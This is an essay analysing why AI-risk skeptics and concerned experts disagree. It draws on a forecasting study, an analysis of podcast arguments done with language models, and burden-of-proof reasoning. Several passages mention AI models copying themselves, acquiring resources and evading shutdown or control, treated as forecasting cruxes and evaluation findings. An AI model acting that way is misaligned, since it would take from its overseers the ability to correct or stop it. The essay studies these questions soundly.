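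An ordinary poll could test the effect of framing. Half the sample would say whether companies should be barred from releasing advanced AI until it is proven safe, and the other half whether governments should be barred from restricting it until it is proven dangerous. If large majorities supported both proposals, neither side could cite support for its own proposal as evidence that the public places the burden of proof on the other.

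## Do the stalemates come from facts or from defaults?

Poll answers shift with the options on offer, but the people who debate AI publicly have mostly made up their minds, and hearing more from the other side rarely changes them. Their disagreement could have three sources:

- **Different probabilities.** They expect different things from AI, so they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.
- **Different starting points.** They have seen the same evidence but began with different ideas of what is normal, so it leaves them with different estimates.
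- **Different rules for acting.** They could agree on the probability and still disagree about what anyone should do at that level of risk.

Two research teams have tried to find where advocates and skeptics disagree. One had opponents work together for eight weeks, and the other used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended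 many of them.

The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

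*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the skeptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell only from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention from governments and the public rather than to the discussions.

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement:

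1. The groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments or understood them.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They had different worldviews, which affected how they judged more than just AI.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its account of the other group's case mostly matched what that group had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one revealing omission. The concerned group's list began with the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and the skeptics left this out of their summary of the concerned case. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, but "moderate"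 seems right because there were only 22 participants, all hand-picked.

It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborators to keep their opinions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Some of those researchers had run new studies together, whereas the AI participants could exchange only arguments and forecasts. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, describes the AI project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

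### The best question they could find

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

The crux that promised to narrow the gap most asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

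| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave this finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent, which the researchers combine into about 22 percent. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

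That is about one point less than the current gap. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the crux would close about 5 percent of the disagreement.

All of the expected narrowing comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find the abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react, so they would end up further apart. The median skeptic would move more than Blake, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance.

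Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The dispute over the "wrong experts" therefore continues even among people who have spent weeks listening to each other.

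Participants may not be good at predicting their own reactions. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second much worse than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median answer was that these events would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 percent. When they spent about an hour, their answer was 17 percent, which was lower than their original estimate of the risk.

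Progress in mathematics would hardly change either group's estimate of the risk from AI. Participants considered whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of a few famous problems, including the remaining Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group gave it 10 percent. The median skeptic's risk estimate would be 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 20 percent if it happened and about 24 percent if it didn't.

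### Checking the answers early

Most of the cruxes have until 2030 to come true, and the METR question is still open. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. The attack on Hugging Face a few months later doesn't obviously change the judgment about shutdown.

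Some forecasts from the institute's earlier tournament have also been checked. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred, which agrees with Todd's finding that they underestimated progress.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. Over the next thousand years, the median skeptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts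 and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as a sign that even some skeptics take the danger seriously.

The two groups disagreed about when these things would happen. The concerned group put a 35 percent chance on such an outcome before 2100 and only 4 percent on the following nine centuries. The skeptics put 7.6 percent on the period before 2100, 12 percent on the century after that and 20 percent on the remaining eight centuries. These are medians for separate questions, so they don't add up to the totals. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

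Timing matters to the burden of proof because a skeptic who expects the danger in the 23rd century can consistently say that today's developers needn't prove anything yet. Evidence can help with this part of the dispute. The skeptics argued that robots would lag behind software, companies would adopt AI slowly and some important tasks would still need people, and researchers can measure all three.

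The agreement about the distant future deserves less weight. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well that far ahead. The thousand-year question also combines extinction with widespread unhappiness, so two people could give the same answer while fearing different outcomes.

### Default success and default failure

A concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, said that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Teshi called these styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

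A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an outcome depends on four independent conditions, and someone who knows nothing about them gives each an even chance. All four will hold with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 percent

The risk of extinction is 6.25 percent if extinction requires all four conditions, and 93.75 percent if survival does. The person is equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference comes from which outcome is assumed when a condition fails. Whately insisted that a presumption has nothing to do with probability, but here the choice of presumption determines the probability estimate.

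When facts are missing, people can also reach different numbers by answering slightly different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably say 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Someone asked whether a star could come up might reasonably say 4/6, because four sides could have one. Skeptics tend to count only the dangers somebody has demonstrated, while advocates tend to also count those nobody has ruled out. If both call the result "the risk", they will seem to disagree about AI when they have only treated the unproven dangers differently.

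Rosenberg and colleagues call differences like these "worldview" disagreements. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group began from the fact that when humans arrived on most continents, many large mammals died out. Both groups accepted Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

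A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned side. The reader reasoned that nobody has ever built an AI smarter than people, or any technology that could kill everyone, so whoever predicts one must explain why the future will be different. The reader thought this also explained why the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments. That explanation seems right, but it doesn't settle who has the burden, because the mammal extinctions are also part of the historical record. The reader would first have to show that AI is more like earlier technologies than like a new species.

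A second reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. This reply would be more convincing if those people also had an excellent record on AI.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must agree if they start from the same probabilities, know each other's conclusions, and know each other to be rational. The participants knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, so they must have started from different probabilities, doubted each other's reasoning, or reasoned badly themselves. Their answers about whose change of mind would matter show plenty of doubt about each other's reasoning, so different starting points are probably not the whole explanation.

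### How much evidence would close the gap

The formula behind Sagan's rule shows how far apart the groups finished. A probability of 0.12 percent is odds of about 0.0012, and 20 percent is odds of 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives

0.25 / 0.0012 ≈ 208

To move from the skeptics' final estimate to the concerned group's, a person would need evidence that is about 208 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Eight independent findings, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, would be slightly more than enough. Several incidents at one company might not be independent, though, because they could share a single cause.

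No single event in the study would bring the median skeptic close to 20 percent. The median skeptic says METR's finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Getting from there to 20 percent would take further evidence with a ratio of about 25. Even two escalating disasters, in which AI killed 10,000 people and then 100,000, or did comparable economic damage, would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 1.3 percent.

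The advocate may not need the skeptic to agree on the probability, because people can agree on a policy without that. One skeptic in the study called even a 1 percent risk high. Another thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25. Going from 0.12 percent to 1 percent takes a ratio of only about 8, so METR's finding alone could be enough. The median skeptic already put the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of people at 1 percent. By the second skeptic's rule, the typical skeptic in the study should already support the same policies as the concerned group.

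Many skeptics outside the study don't follow that rule. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't restrict anyone because of a 1 percent estimate that nobody can check. But the figure of 208 measures how far apart the groups' beliefs are, and they could need much weaker evidence to agree on a particular law.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied people who had argued in public without trying to agree. It used interviews from 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, values,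 and definitions.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same guest. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The models looked for the premises that clashed and identified the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the guests settled all the others. The table compares each type's share of the roots with its share of everything the guests argued from:

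| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4 percent, approximately. Guests spent much of their time on facts but disagreed about them much less often than about what will happen and what will cause it. The method can also detect conflicts over values. When guests discussed AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, though that figure comes from far fewer conversations.

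The result is plausible, but it depends heavily on the models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries that models had also written, and accepted 196 without reservation. But extracting an argument is easier than deciding which of several disagreements is the root. In most pairs, the guests never spoke to each other, so nobody knows which differences a conversation would have cleared up. One podcast host also chose all the guests.

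A more important problem here is that none of the five types fits a rule about the burden of proof. The models would probably label both "developers must prove safety before release" and "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" as values, since that type includes judgements about what people should do and the others are facts, forecasts, causal claims and definitions. Some of the 11.1 percent could therefore be disagreement about the burden of proof.

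The models could also miss such a rule altogether. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and that people can manage them by developing AI gradually. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever. In the models, they disagree about two matters of forecasting and causation, whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures, and about whether history is a good guide.

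Besides those disagreements, Yampolskiy and LeCun seem to apply different standards of proof. Yampolskiy argues that software is never free of bugs and that verification never reaches complete certainty. LeCun could accept both points and still say that people can manage the risk, as they do with aircraft. To judge which of them is right, we first have to decide whether developers must guarantee safety or meet a lower standard.

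Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that speakers leave their values unspoken. They reply that their models fill in missing premises, and that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. The first reply is reasonable, although the models can fill a gap only with one of the five types. The second is weak, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants mainly for probabilities. A person's estimate of a risk doesn't show their rule for what to do if the risk is 1 percent, so that study could not have ruled out a conflict over rules.

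Koçak and colleagues therefore have good evidence that disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity is mostly about forecasts and causes. Neither team tested whether people who settled those questions would then agree on a law.

### Exchanging the probabilities

A thought experiment can separate belief from default. When Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, Tegmark put the risk above 90 percent and Ball put it at about 0.01 percent. Their figures described different events, so assume that both refer to AI taking control and killing large numbers of people if governments pass no new laws. Now suppose the two men swapped figures but kept their own rules for deciding what to do. The dispute comes from the probabilities if both men would then change their policies, and from the rules if neither would.

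The first case is two imaginary debaters who decide by the threshold formula, one who puts the probability of danger at 0.01 percent and one who puts it at 90 percent. The first would support a restriction only if the loss it would prevent if the danger is real is more than 9,999 times the harm it would do in a false alarm. (With the 0.1 percent that the host wrongly attributed to Ball, that limit would be 999.) For the second, the loss prevented would only have to be more than about a ninth of that harm. Swapping their probabilities would reverse both decisions on any restriction between those limits. They would agree only on measures that do very little harm, which both would accept, and nearly useless ones, which both would reject. For people who reason like this, the difference in probabilities would explain almost all of a dispute over a ban, but they could agree about publishing test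 results whatever probabilities they held.

Tegmark and Ball don't reason only like this, and nobody asked them to exchange figures, so their answers have to come from what they said about their rules:

| Policy | Tegmark at 0.01% | Ball at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose tests and incidents | Would probably still support it | Would still support it |
| Companies make a safety case before release | Would probably still support it, expecting most to pass | Would probably support it |
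| Nobody builds superintelligence until scientists and the public agree | Would have much less reason to support it | Might support it, but would fear giving one group control |

Tegmark's comparison with medicines doesn't depend on a high probability of catastrophe, since drug companies have to test even medicines they expect to be harmless. If he thought the probability was only 0.01 percent, he would probably still ask companies to show that their systems meet a standard, but he would have trouble explaining why nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence in the meantime.

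Ball would have to change his position more. He wants rules to grow out of experience over about a decade, and has admitted that holding companies liable is no use if everyone is dead. He could hardly recommend waiting if he thought AI would probably kill him in the meantime. He would still worry about industries capturing the regulator, so he might want a different restriction from Tegmark's, but he would want one soon. Ball presents his high burden of proof as a general rule for regulation, but it depends a good deal on his belief that this danger is remote.

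The exchange suggests that the two men's beliefs explain most of their dispute about a ban, while Tegmark's default explains why he would want safety cases even if he agreed with Ball about the risk. But their risk estimates are so extreme that they may hide differences in the rules. If both men thought the risk was 1 percent, Tegmark would probably call it intolerable and Ball might still say that nobody had justified a regulator, so their disagreement would mostly be about the rule.

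### What evidence bears on each source

Evidence about AI can change people's probability estimates. Incidents, tests of whether models can evade control, and data on how quickly companies adopt AI all bear on the forecasts and causal claims that divided the podcast guests. Agreement may come slowly, since even the best crux would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied. The researchers didn't ask how several surprising events together would change people's estimates, and the combined effect could be larger.

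Starting points are harder to test because each side can fit most new incidents into the view it already holds. Evidence from outside AI would be more useful. Researchers could take old predictions that rested on long theoretical arguments, and others that assumed slow change, and count how often each kind came true. They could also give both groups problems from other fields. One forum reader asked whether the concerned side trusts long chains of theory on other subjects or only on AI, which might be special pleading. Rosenberg and colleagues want to investigate that too. If skeptics accepted such arguments in economics, say, but not about AI, the same criticism would apply to them.

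**Rules for acting** can't be tested by studying AI. Researchers can find out whether someone has a separate rule by asking what they would do at several different probabilities, and whether they would accept the same risk from a reactor or a new drug. But this would only identify the rule, and the person would still have to defend it. Two people could agree on every forecast and still want opposite laws if one shares Aguirre's objection to imposing a danger without permission and the other shares Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting people because of contested beliefs.
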